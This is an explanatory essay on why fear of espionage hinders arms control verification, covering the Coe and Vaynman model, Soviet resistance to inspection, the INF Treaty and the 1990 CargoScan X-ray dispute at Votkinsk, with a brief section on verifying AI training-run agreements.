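# Fear of Espionage in Arms Control Verification, and Information Barriers as a Remedy

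## How checking compliance can also gather intelligence

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, test or deploy. Verification means gathering and judging evidence about whether the parties are complying. States can do some of this from outside, with satellites, seismometers and spies, but the rest has to happen on the other side's territory. For example, a team might visit a missile base to confirm that it holds no launchers of a banned type. The team answers the treaty question by looking in the shelters and counting what is there, but it also learns where the shelters stand and which roads lead out of the base, which is much of what an air force would need to plan a strike on it.

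In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) use a base inspection of this sort to explain why so many arms races continue without any agreed limit. They quote a top secret 1963 paper, prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose analysts already thought that the Soviet Union objected to inspectors mainly because access to its territory would give the United States more targets.

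The host is the party that opens its site, weapon, computer or model to checking, and the inspector is the party or international body that does the checking. On-site inspection means checking by people or instruments inside the host's territory or facility. Anything it reveals beyond whether the host is complying is collateral information. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats some collateral information as inevitable. Inspectors checking that a chemical factory makes no weapons will normally see only peaceful activity, so nearly everything they see is collateral information.

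Governments have long tried to estimate the value of the intelligence that inspections can yield. In 1951 CIA analysts expected that inspectors on either side would pick up facts about the economy, the quality of weapons, the training of troops and the upkeep of equipment. They thought the United States would learn more in general, because Soviet society was so closed, but that the Soviet Union would gain heavily from detailed inspection of atomic research. In *Verification Technologies* (1991), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment studied agreed surveillance flights and listed targeting among the uses of collateral information. It thought that limiting the loss of such information might matter more to a country than the price of the flights.

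### What hosts hide, and why

Hosts risk revealing three kinds of secrets to inspectors. The first is military vulnerability, which covers whatever would help an enemy fight, such as where forces are, how low stocks are, or how a ruler's bodyguard works. The second is weapon design. When US officials considered a freeze on missiles in 1964, they feared that inspectors examining re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, would learn about the warheads and the devices that help them get past defences. The third is commercial know-how, which companies could lose to competitors through an inspection that their government agreed to. A host can make military information less useful by moving a launcher or refilling a depot, but nobody can take back a warhead design or a production process once a rival has understood it.

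A host may comply with a treaty and still refuse inspectors access, either to protect a secret of this kind or to hide its weakness. Between the world wars Britain resisted inspection of its forces, and Coe and Vaynman found the reason in cabinet papers. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had become dangerously low, a risk that Britain could run only while other countries did not know about it. Ministers were thinking particularly of France, which Britain had promised under the Locarno Treaty to help against a German attack. An inspection that exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard" would have shown the French how little that promise was worth. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister in the late 1980s, later wrote that his country's resistance to inspection had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and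 inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman take him to mean mainly weaknesses that would have embarrassed Soviet leaders at home, rather than ones that the United States could have used in a war.

The remaining motive is to hide a violation, and an outsider often cannot tell it from the others because the evidence that would settle the matter is inside the building. A host with a legitimate secret cannot prove its good faith by showing the secret, a weak host will not admit its weakness, and a cheating host will claim to be protecting legitimate secrets because no other excuse is respectable. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of guilt wherever honest states would refuse nearly as often as dishonest ones. Coe and Vaynman think US officials misjudged Iraq this way before the 2003 war, taking the regime's fear of being overthrown for proof of hidden weapons. A state may also have both a legitimate secret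 and a violation to hide at the same site.

### The Coe and Vaynman model

Two rivals could save money by agreeing to keep their arms at current levels, and neither would be worse placed against the other, yet rivals seldom make such agreements. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because either state could end the other's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Their model is meant to explain why states don't allow this.

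The model has two players, a host that may arm and an inspector that may respond. In each round, the inspector proposes how to divide whatever the two are disputing. The host decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring, and then whether to try to arm. An attempt has a cost *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the inspector detects it with probability τ, which is higher when the host is open. The inspector can abandon bargaining at any point for a costly response, which might be an invasion, an air strike, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The model's new feature is that openness also changes how each side would fare in that conflict, and can help the inspector and hurt the host.

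Take the host's temptation to cheat first. The host will keep a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the total value the deal saves compared with its collapse, G is what the host would gain by becoming newly armed instead of being caught and punished, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the next round. The left side is the reward the host stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating comes to light, either because the new weapons appear or because the inspector spots a failed attempt. The right side is the host's temptation to cheat. The lowest τ that satisfies the inequality is the transparency needed for assurance, which can be well short of certainty. It rises when the host could arm quickly or when the new weapons would greatly shift the balance of power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011),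 the United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond.

The inspector may also be tempted to break the deal. The more it sees, the better it would do in a conflict, and with enough access it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. It cannot credibly promise otherwise. Formally, a deal holds only if what the inspector could take by exploiting its access, plus what the host could take by ending inspections and arming openly, does not exceed the total value available. The amount the inspector could take grows with access, so this condition limits how much transparency the host can safely allow. If assurance requires more than that, no deal exists, and a compromise on access would leave the inspector unconvinced and the host exposed.

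In the model, if openness had no effect on the military balance, some deal would always be possible, even with a host that could arm very fast, and its monitoring would never have to be perfect. Fear of cheating is therefore not enough to explain an arms race; openness itself must also carry some danger. Without a deal, the host stays closed even though everybody knows it is arming, and it does so only to avoid helping an enemy. Coe and Vaynman also worked out a version in which both sides arm and both inspect, where a severe enough problem on either side rules out an agreement.

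The risk of espionage depends on the weapon and on what else the host keeps nearby. Producing plutonium or enriched uranium is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Turning that material into bombs is quick, small-scale work that could happen at many military bases and be mistaken for ordinary explosives testing. To verify a ban on that work with the same confidence, inspectors would need access to much more sensitive sites.

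Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector needs access to 80% of a site's rooms, records and equipment for reliable detection. Each percentage point of access exposes one unit of sensitive information, and the host will tolerate losing at most 30 units. The host can therefore accept only 30% access, and a compromise at 55% would satisfy neither side. An information barrier between the inspector and the site, meaning equipment and procedures that take in secret measurements and release only an agreed result, could reduce the exposure. If it cuts exposure to a third of a unit per point, 80% access exposes about 27 units and a deal becomes possible. Any barrier that brings exposure below 0.375 units per point would be enough. But if the barrier also makes the inspector's evidence coarser, so that detection needs 95% access, exposure rises to almost 32 units and the host can no longer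 accept the deal. The host also has to trust that so little leaks, and the inspector has to trust the result the barrier releases.

### How well the explanation holds

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three sets of negotiations, chosen to differ in period, weapons and type of state: the dispute over Iraq's weapons between 1990 and 2003, the great powers' disarmament talks between the world wars, and the superpower talks of the Cold War. The interwar record fits the model well. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build in open yards, where spies and newspapers could follow their progress. But a factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. France insisted on inspectors, Britain refused them, and the powers agreed to no limits on aircraft or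 armies.

Coe and Vaynman compared failed Cold War talks with later successes on similar weapons. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, when checking it would have required inspectors. The SALT I agreement succeeded after satellites could count launchers, and the negotiators limited launchers for that reason. Talks on intermediate-range missiles failed in the early 1980s over very broad inspections but produced the INF Treaty in 1987 with narrower ones.

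This is careful historical work on a small number of cases. The arms races in them account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the arming would have stopped had inspection been safe. The INF case also complicates the argument. American engineers did find less revealing ways to inspect, the kind of change the model describes, but Soviet political leaders also decided, over the objections of their own general staff, that inspection was less dangerous than the military had claimed. The severity of the problem, as Coe and Vaynman measure it, is therefore partly a matter of opinion, and a change of government can alter it.

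The main objection is that politics may account for the same failures. In *No Losers*, Perkovich attributes the decay of the nuclear agreements that helped end the Cold War to domestic politics that punish compromise, as well as to new technologies and rivalries among more than two powers. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), notes that states often enter negotiations to gain an advantage over the other side. Trachtenberg, in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), goes further and argues that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order and so do not share the American interest in stability that an agreement would serve.

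On domestic politics, Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter. If inspection were harmless, a government could demand as much of it as its most suspicious faction wanted, and the quarrel would end. This is persuasive about hawks who want better inspection, but less so about those who want no treaty and ask for inspections they expect the other side to refuse. Coe and Vaynman also reply that even leaders who believe in military superiority should prefer to get it by agreement, because that is cheaper. But their model assumes that both sides know what a conflict would bring. If two states each expect to win the arms race, they have no agreed result to write into a treaty, so Trachtenberg's objection still holds at least in that case.

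In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states, and argues that they come about when political upheaval, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest, creates doubt about an adversary. A state that feels sure its rival would cheat won't sign an agreement. If upheaval in the rival's capital makes it less sure, an agreement becomes worth the risk, but only with heavy monitoring. When new doubt arises between states that had trusted each other informally, they hedge with a written agreement and light monitoring. In 1987 US officials were unsure what to make of the new leadership in Moscow, while Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Ronald Reagan's falling popularity and the Republican losses in the 1986 elections. The two countries signed the INF Treaty that December.

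Vaynman keeps the earlier argument that monitoring reveals vulnerabilities and that states weigh this against the assurance it gives. The two accounts are fairly compatible if upheaval helps determine when rivals will consider an agreement, and the danger of exposing vulnerabilities limits which inspections they can then accept.

### The secrets of an AI developer

The same reasoning now appears in proposals to monitor artificial intelligence, which use some technical terms. A training run is the long computation in which a developer feeds data through a model and adjusts it until it performs well. Compute is the computing power this takes, often counted in arithmetic operations. The run produces weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method, such as one that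 yields a more capable model from the same compute.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute. To check compliance, an inspector might ask how many chips a data centre holds, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could also show how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, which buildings do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. A single site may therefore hold both military and commercial secrets. Daley adds that software that helps an inspector find an undeclared run will also extract more information from the records the host hands over, including old records kept for better software to read later. In the invented example above, detection would then require less than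 80% access, but each percentage point of access would reveal more.

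## Soviet objections to on-site inspection, 1946 to 1987

For forty years Soviet leaders resisted American proposals to put inspectors on their territory, often arguing that the inspectors would be spies. Nikita Khrushchev, at least, seems to have believed this. Soviet leaders also had other reasons, which changed with their country's position. In 1946 the main one was that they had a secret bomb programme.

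### The Baruch Plan and Open Skies

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would control the whole industry, starting with the mines. The reference entry *Baruch Plan* describes a system in which countries would stop developing atomic bombs and inspectors would investigate violations. Only the United States had such bombs at the time. Five days later Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union with a proposal for a convention to ban the weapons and destroy existing stocks. At the end of July he told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*.

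The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in Stalin's files which show that Soviet officials soon worried about how their objections to inspection looked. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the delegation, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Stalin then told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The proposal committed him to very little, since the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council. At the end of December ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Soviet veto meant that the plan could go no further.

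In August 1945 Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The Soviet response to the Baruch Plan can therefore be explained without fear of espionage, since the plan's inspectors would have been looking for exactly the kind of programme Stalin was running. Of the possible motives for refusing inspection, protecting that programme comes closest to hiding a violation, although there was not yet an agreement to violate.

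By 1955 the Soviet Union had its own nuclear weapons, and its diplomats had a more considered argument against inspection. On 10 May they accepted Western positions on the size of armies and the timing of nuclear disarmament, but argued that states distrusted one another too much to open factories and other sites basic to their security. They added that a government could make bombs in secret even with inspectors present or, as the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, put it, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control." An inspection agreement, they said, would therefore create "a false sense of security".

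Soviet negotiators offered fixed posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where observers could watch for preparations for a surprise attack. These observers would see troop movements but not what went on inside factories. According to Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, Western governments wanted inspectors to enter any installation their duties required, while Soviet negotiators wanted the agreement to specify which places inspectors could enter.

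President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies that July at a summit in Geneva. Eisenhower's *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1955) restated the plan, under which the two countries would exchange information about their military establishments and let each other's aircraft inspect them from above. Although the terms were equal, the United States stood to learn more, as the CIA's analysts had expected in 1951, because American bases were much easier to find out about than Soviet ones.

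The proposal also put inspection ahead of disarmament. Western leaders at Geneva presented their control measures as a first step toward later arms cuts. In September the American negotiator, Harold Stassen, placed a "reservation" on every disarmament position his government had taken before the summit. The Soviet Union would have given up much of its secrecy at once, with no agreed reductions in return.

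Bulganin raised objections in a letter that September, and the Soviet Union kept refusing as the United States changed its offer. According to a declassified American chronology held by the human rights group ICAAD, the United States proposed in October to extend the flights to other countries, which would have included American overseas bases. The following March it suggested a trial over a strip of land 300 miles long and 100 miles wide in each country. The chronology records that the Soviet Union rejected this too. A strip that size would have exposed only a small part of the Soviet Union, so its leaders were probably also worried about setting a precedent.

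### The quarrel over test-ban visits

The two sides came much closer to agreement in the talks on banning nuclear tests, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened in Geneva in October 1958. Instruments abroad could not always distinguish an earthquake from an underground explosion, so the Western governments wanted to send teams to inspect the sites of some doubtful tremors. Soviet negotiators at first insisted on what amounted to a veto over each visit (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*), but later dropped this demand. By the spring of 1960, the main questions left were the number of visits and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests. The three leaders had a chance to settle them at a summit in Paris, but lost it after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Soviet territory on 1 May.

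Soviet suspicion of on-site inspection had some basis. American officials sincerely doubted that instruments were enough, but they also thought inspection could open Soviet society to what Eisenhower, in early 1959, called "qualified observers". In November 1961 the Soviet government withdrew its earlier acceptance of on-site inspection altogether. Time magazine reported in 1962 that Moscow was calling inspection legalised espionage.

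The United States originally based its demand on a sampling rule of one visit for every five unidentified events. The American negotiator Arthur Dean explained the rule in a letter that the State Department forwarded (Dean 1963, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). Soviet scientists thought their country had no more than 60 such events a year, which would mean 12 visits. American scientists thought there were many more, and the United States set the maximum at 20 visits, for 100 events. By the autumn of 1962, better instruments had allowed Dean to lower the demand to between eight and ten visits, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than two or three.

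Dean told Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, that a quota of two or three visits a year would amount to one. The United States would never want to use its last visit, he argued, because it would then have none for the rest of the year, and once it had used one, the two governments would argue over whether it could use the others. Dean was also unsure whether Moscow was offering visits that inspectors could demand, or only visits to which it might invite them.

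Khrushchev came to believe that Dean had hinted at accepting between two and four visits. Dean denied it, and said he had answered "emphatically no" when Kuznetsov first asked about two or three. But by Dean's own account, Kuznetsov reminded him that he had once spoken of a "small" number, and Dean explained what he had meant by "small". Dean gave this account in a letter written three months after the conversation for the official record of the Geneva conference, so it is hardly neutral evidence. It does show how each side could have come away from the conversation with a different number in mind.

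*Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963) responded directly to Khrushchev's worry that inspectors might spy on the way to a site. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precautions during the journey, as long as the inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place and could move freely within a small area there. He also recognised that a suspicious tremor might occur near a secret defence installation, and thought the two governments could make arrangements for such cases. His proposal was an early version of what negotiators later called managed access, in which the host may control what inspectors see but must still answer their question about compliance.

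Kennedy rejected Khrushchev's suggestion that visits be confined to earthquake zones, because tremors would be most suspicious where earthquakes were rare. He also promised to keep inspection separate from collecting other information about the Soviet Union. Khrushchev had little reason to trust that promise from the government that had sent the U-2. In January he replied that he still thought inspection unnecessary and had offered two or three visits only for the sake of an agreement.

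In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote jointly to Khrushchev that the West had reduced the number of visits it sought from about twenty to seven. Their letter, printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), said that the gap between seven and three "should not be impossible to resolve". They suggested a quota covering several years, which the parties could use more flexibly. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* carried a report that the figure was 30 visits over seven years, slightly more than four a year. According to Burr and Montford, Kennedy was willing to consider as few as five or six a year if the two sides could agree on how the visits would work.

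Fear of spying doesn't easily explain why the talks failed over the difference between three and seven visits. If precautions could make a visit nearly harmless, seven would not have been much more dangerous than three, and if each visit was a serious danger, three were already too many. On the American side, with 60 doubtful events a year, inspectors choosing at random would have had about a 12% chance of visiting a given event under a quota of seven and a 5% chance under a quota of three. In practice they would have picked the most suspicious events, which would have improved the odds under either quota.

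Both leaders also had critics at home who opposed a ban for other reasons. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing to preserve the US lead in nuclear weapons, and Kennedy needed the Senate to approve any treaty. Khrushchev's own military had pressed him to resume testing in 1961. The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of visits and leave the details for later, while the Western governments would not agree on a number until they knew what inspectors would be allowed to do.

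Khrushchev, irritated, told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured inspection worked for governments "seeking to introduce spies into USSR". That August the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Tests could continue underground, where a ban would have required the disputed visits.

### Why Khrushchev wanted secrecy

On 25 July 1962, just before leaving his post as American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson spent about five hours with Khrushchev in two meetings. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the conversations includes his telegrams, which report that Khrushchev kept bringing up the U-2. Khrushchev said that every country had spies, but that sending a plane across a frontier was essentially an act of war. He complained that the Americans wanted to know where his rocket bases were, and said he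 could always camouflage them.

Thompson asked why the Soviet government had not seriously considered the American plan for inspection by zones. The United States had designed it to meet the Soviet demand that inspection be proportional to disarmament. Each country would open its territory one part at a time, so if the first stage cut weapons by 30%, inspectors could enter only 30% of the zones.

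Khrushchev objected that the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases and that the Americans already knew where they were, so they could easily arrange to inspect them all. If a third of the zones contained all the bases, for example, and the inspectors could choose where to go, opening even 30% of the zones would expose nearly every base in the first stage. He also pointed out that nobody could check a 30% cut without knowing the total. Thompson answered that learning the total would not mean inspecting every missile, but Khrushchev dismissed this.

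Three days later, Thompson concluded in a message from Copenhagen that Khrushchev was "obsessed" with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but "probably more important he wants to conceal his relative ...". Thompson expected Khrushchev to allow at most one or two test-ban visits a year, and probably none.

Khrushchev's own words give good support for this. He said that the Americans knew where his bases were, so their locations were unlikely to be all he wanted to hide. Later, in a passage of his memoirs that Burr and Montford quote, he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Still, Thompson's "probably" is about right, because the two motives are hard to separate. An enemy who knows that a country has only a few missiles, and knows where they are, might hope to destroy them all in a first strike, so having few missiles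 gave Khrushchev more reason to hide the location of each one.

American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, and Thompson thought Soviet secrecy was losing its value. He suggested in his telegram that disarmament talks might advance if Khrushchev learned how much American intelligence could already see. He also argued that secrecy harmed the Soviet Union because it led the American military to prepare for threats that might not exist. Khrushchev admitted that his country might have given secrecy too much importance, but said his own people had shown him pictures of airfields, factories and even individual planes. Thompson took these to be satellite pictures. Khrushchev said they did not show what the planes were for or what the factories made, and that it was "always possible conceal essential information".

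Satellites therefore weakened the case for hiding the location of a large base, but revealed much less about what happened under a roof. They also made some inspections unnecessary, as with the launcher limits of SALT I. Inspectors were then needed mostly to see what satellites could not, which was also what the host still had a reason to hide. Satellites alone did not change the Soviet position, since Moscow resisted intrusive inspection for more than twenty years after Thompson's conversation.

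### The Soviet reversal

The Soviet Union first clearly broke with its opposition to on-site inspection in September 1986, when 35 states meeting in Stockholm agreed on measures to make a surprise attack in Europe less likely. It accepted inspections of military activities on its territory, with no right to refuse them. No state had to accept more than three a year, and inspectors could not enter restricted military areas. Despite these limits, foreign officers could now enter the country at short notice to check on its army.

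A much larger one followed in the talks on intermediate-range missiles. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach targets across Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy comparable missiles while seeking limits through negotiation, and in 1981 President Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give up the whole class. Satellites had difficulty finding mobile missiles. In early 1988, after the Soviet government declared 650 SS-20s, the Defense Intelligence Agency thought there were at least 1,000, according to a newspaper article filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

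American officials did not expect to get inspectors into the Soviet Union to settle such questions. CIA (1985), an internal note to the agency's director, asked why the United States would want an agreement that depended on inspecting a country so "neurotic about secrecy and deception".

The change came from the top of the Soviet government. In a February 1987 memorandum to Mikhail Gorbachev, published by the National Security Archive (2019), Alexander Yakovlev argued that Reagan was politically weak and that only a major Soviet initiative would produce an arms agreement before he left office. The next day the Politburo agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from long-range weapons and missile defence. When George Shultz, the US secretary of state, raised verification in Moscow on 14 April, Gorbachev offered him a more thorough inspection system than the Americans were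 prepared to accept.

Gorbachev had less to lose from inspection than Khrushchev did. The Soviet Union no longer had a small missile force whose size it needed to conceal, and it would destroy the missiles under discussion. In July he agreed to eliminate them worldwide, dropping an earlier plan that would have let each side keep 100 warheads outside Europe. This made checking simpler, because any banned missile found after the elimination period would be a violation, regardless of where it was or how many others there were.

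The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States destroyed 846. Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet position on verification became a symbol of growing trust between the two governments. But Gorbachev never had to carry out his most sweeping offer on verification, because by then the Americans no longer wanted it.

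### Washington's retreat from "any time and place"

In March 1987 American negotiators proposed what was probably the most intrusive inspection system any government had put forward in arms talks. Each side would permanently station about 200 people at between six and fourteen of the other's missile facilities. Inspectors could also visit any suspect site at short notice, and the host could not refuse. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* reported an official's comment that Soviet inspectors could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters. He did not think they would try it, because the United States would then demand to visit KGB headquarters and the Soviets had more to lose from such an exchange.

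This reasoning depended on the Soviet Union remaining more secretive than the United States. Once Gorbachev agreed to on-site inspection, American agencies had to consider what Soviet inspectors would see. In early August Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, acknowledged in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987) that the intelligence agencies were divided over the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American production plants, and that some wanted exemptions.

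Later that month Reagan approved a much narrower proposal, which dropped continuous inspection of missile production, assembly and maintenance plants and sharply limited short-notice visits to suspect sites. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reports the officials' reasons. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy had demanded a ban on short-notice visits wherever inspectors might see sensitive intelligence-gathering equipment or nuclear weapon technology. Britain and West Germany objected to Soviet inspections of suspected American missile sites near their own sensitive bases. As a secondary reason, officials said that eliminating the missiles worldwide would make a hidden force harder to maintain, because its support facilities would have to be eliminated too.

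The evidence about contractors is thinner and second-hand. A Pentagon official told Time that the idea of Soviet inspectors walking through a missile plant belonging to the contractor Martin Marietta "drove our people up the wall". "Our people" may have meant Pentagon staff, company staff or both. Senator Dale Bumpers had already said in March that Congress would have to pass a new law before Soviet inspectors could enter private plants, though Pentagon officials doubted that one was needed.

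Time also reported that some American hard-liners had liked the original proposal because they expected Moscow to reject it, and that the FBI and the CIA began to resist when they feared Moscow might accept. The administration had asked for access it was not ready to give in return, and had probably not thought hard about giving it while a Soviet refusal seemed certain.

Conservatives accused Reagan of giving up too much. *Telephone Conservation with Richard Perle, 11/18* (Dawson, 1987) records that Perle, until recently a senior Pentagon official, complained to the White House in November that haste was leading the United States to give way on verification, "the most crucial issue". Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, defended the treaty a week after the signing in a speech that the CIA kept in the same file as the missile estimates. He said that only inspections at any time and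 in any place could offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles, but that giving Soviet inspectors that right on American territory was "not in our own interests". He still thought the treaty was verifiable, because the United States would notice if the Soviet Union tested a hidden missile, trained troops to use it or maintained its bases.

Under the final treaty, inspectors could count the missiles, watch their destruction and return to former missile sites at short notice. American inspectors could also monitor what left the Soviet plant that had assembled the SS-20. But inspectors had no general right to enter other places they found suspicious. In this respect the treaty was closer to the Soviet position of 1955, that an agreement would specify which places inspectors could enter, than to the American proposal of March 1987.

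## The X-ray dispute at the Votkinsk missile plant, 1990

The INF Treaty banned the SS-20, but the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, which had assembled it, stayed open. The plant, in a closed city in the Ural Mountains, now assembled the SS-25, a mobile intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. From July 1988, a team of up to 30 Americans lived beside the plant and checked what came out. They could patrol the fence and inspect vehicles at the gate but could not go inside.

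The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were hard to tell apart. Their first stages were similar, and they left the plant in similar railcars, inside sealed canisters of similar size and weight. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. An inspector could identify the missile from that 20-centimetre difference, but seeing much more would reveal how the Soviet Union built one of its most modern weapons. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the official history of the American inspections, has a chapter on the plant gates that is also online as the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

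The American side had insisted on a permanent watch at the gate, according to the National Academies Press' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. The proposal to let inspectors use sensors and imaging devices on the railcars, however, came from Soviet negotiators. The treaty also let the Americans pick a missile at random and have its canister opened, eight times a year. This was a deterrent, but it left gaps. If the plant shipped a hypothetical 80 missiles a year, a single hidden SS-20 would have had a one in ten chance of being in an opened canister.

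The Americans chose an X-ray system called CargoScan, which could check every missile. A cable pulled the railcar along a siding past a powerful X-ray source. The United States did not consider its monitoring of the plant complete until CargoScan was working.

### What the X-ray could show

On 21 December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum on how inspectors would use their equipment. Its text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, limits CargoScan to a small part of the missile. The image could cover the 307-centimetre cylindrical part of the SS-25's second stage, plus 25 centimetres at the end where the scan began and 7 at the other. The railcar would take about 20 seconds to travel these 339 centimetres.

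Most of the stage's width was off limits too. The negotiators drew two imaginary lines along the missile, 69.5 centimetres on either side of its centre line, and the image could show only what lay between those lines and the outer surface of the canister. This left two long strips, one along the top edge of the stage and one along the bottom, with an excluded band 139 centimetres high between them. The casing of a rocket stage curves inwards at its ends. The image had to include the four points where those curves crossed the two lines, so that inspectors could see where the stage began and ended.

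Each pixel covered 7.2 millimetres, so the whole image was about 471 pixels long. The cylindrical part of an SS-25 second stage would take up 426 of them. A stage 20 centimetres shorter would appear about 28 pixels shorter, so an error of a pixel or two at each end would not have hidden the difference.

The same image would have been of little use to a missile designer. A solid-fuel motor usually has a hollow channel down the middle, whose shape governs how the fuel burns, and any such channel would have been in the excluded band. Parts a few millimetres across were smaller than a pixel. The image also left out the other stages and the front of the missile, so inspectors had to identify the whole missile from one part. In principle, the Soviet Union could have cheated by giving the SS-20 a longer second stage, but that would have required designing and testing a largely new missile.

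The Soviet side had its own ways to guard against X-raying outside the window. Soviet staff fixed markers to the railcar to show where the beam should go on and off, and gave the Americans the figures for setting the height of the X-ray detectors. Soviet staff could also put a shield in front of any part of the missile outside the window, and use their own instruments to measure the beam's power and record when it was on.

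Before each scan, Soviet staff also attached small radiation detectors to the side of the railcar nearest the source, some inside the permitted area and some outside it. The Soviets and Americans both read the detectors afterwards. If the beam had strayed outside the permitted area, the Americans had to erase the recording in front of Soviet staff and repeat the scan. The shield gave better protection, because erasing the recording could not undo what an operator had already seen on the screen.

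CargoScan was thus an early information barrier that relied mainly on geometry and metal. Unlike the electronic barriers that weapons laboratories later built for warheads, it let inspectors see the measurement while keeping the secret parts out of the image.

Both sides need to trust a measuring device, and this arrangement favoured the inspectors. Authentication is the inspector's assurance that the device works as declared and gives accurate readings, and the Americans had supplied CargoScan, calibrated it and controlled the railcar's movement through it. Certification, the host's assurance that the device will not reveal its secrets, was harder. The memorandum entitled the Soviet side to examine the equipment, receive its manuals, watch its installation, and have it removed if it could do anything unconnected with the treaty, but the Soviets still had a foreign machine containing foreign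 computers at the gate of a secret factory.

Weaker X-rays could also have protected the missile. *Portable Radiography for Arms Control Verification* (Morris, 1991) describes a test of this at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, using a mock-up of an SS-25 in its canister. A portable machine with a maximum energy of 150,000 electronvolts showed the insulation in the canister wall and the edge of the rocket case, but nothing inside the case. CargoScan's X-rays went up to 9 million electronvolts, so it had to rely on the window and the coarse pixels to protect the missile.

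A weak source would have protected the interior even if aimed at the wrong place. But it might not have worked at Votkinsk, because the beam also had to pass through a closed railcar. Morris found that low-energy images lost contrast sharply once an object was equivalent to about two centimetres of steel.

### The standoff of March 1990

CargoScan was completed late. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its building and most of its equipment were in place by mid-November 1989, but the X-ray source was installed only in January 1990, after the memorandum was signed. Lifflander (2015), one of the American inspectors at Votkinsk, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the treaty's opponents in Washington, such as Senator Jesse Helms, were using the delay as evidence that nobody could verify peace.

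In February the Americans declared the machine ready. Soviet officials disagreed, and late that month they raised concerns about storing data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American site commander, Roy Peterson, answered each concern and argued that the treaty and the memorandum already authorised the system.

The Soviet side had a better case than this suggests, because the memorandum allowed the two sides three months after installation to test the detectors that would show where the beam had gone. If that period began with the January installation, it ran until April, and on 1 March the Soviet side may still have been waiting for its main means of checking the window.

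On that day a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The inspectors measured it by hand, confirmed that it held a missile and asked to scan it. The Soviet side would not move it into the scanner. By agreement, it went instead into a heated inspection building inside the American area, where the inspectors could watch it while the two governments discussed what to do.

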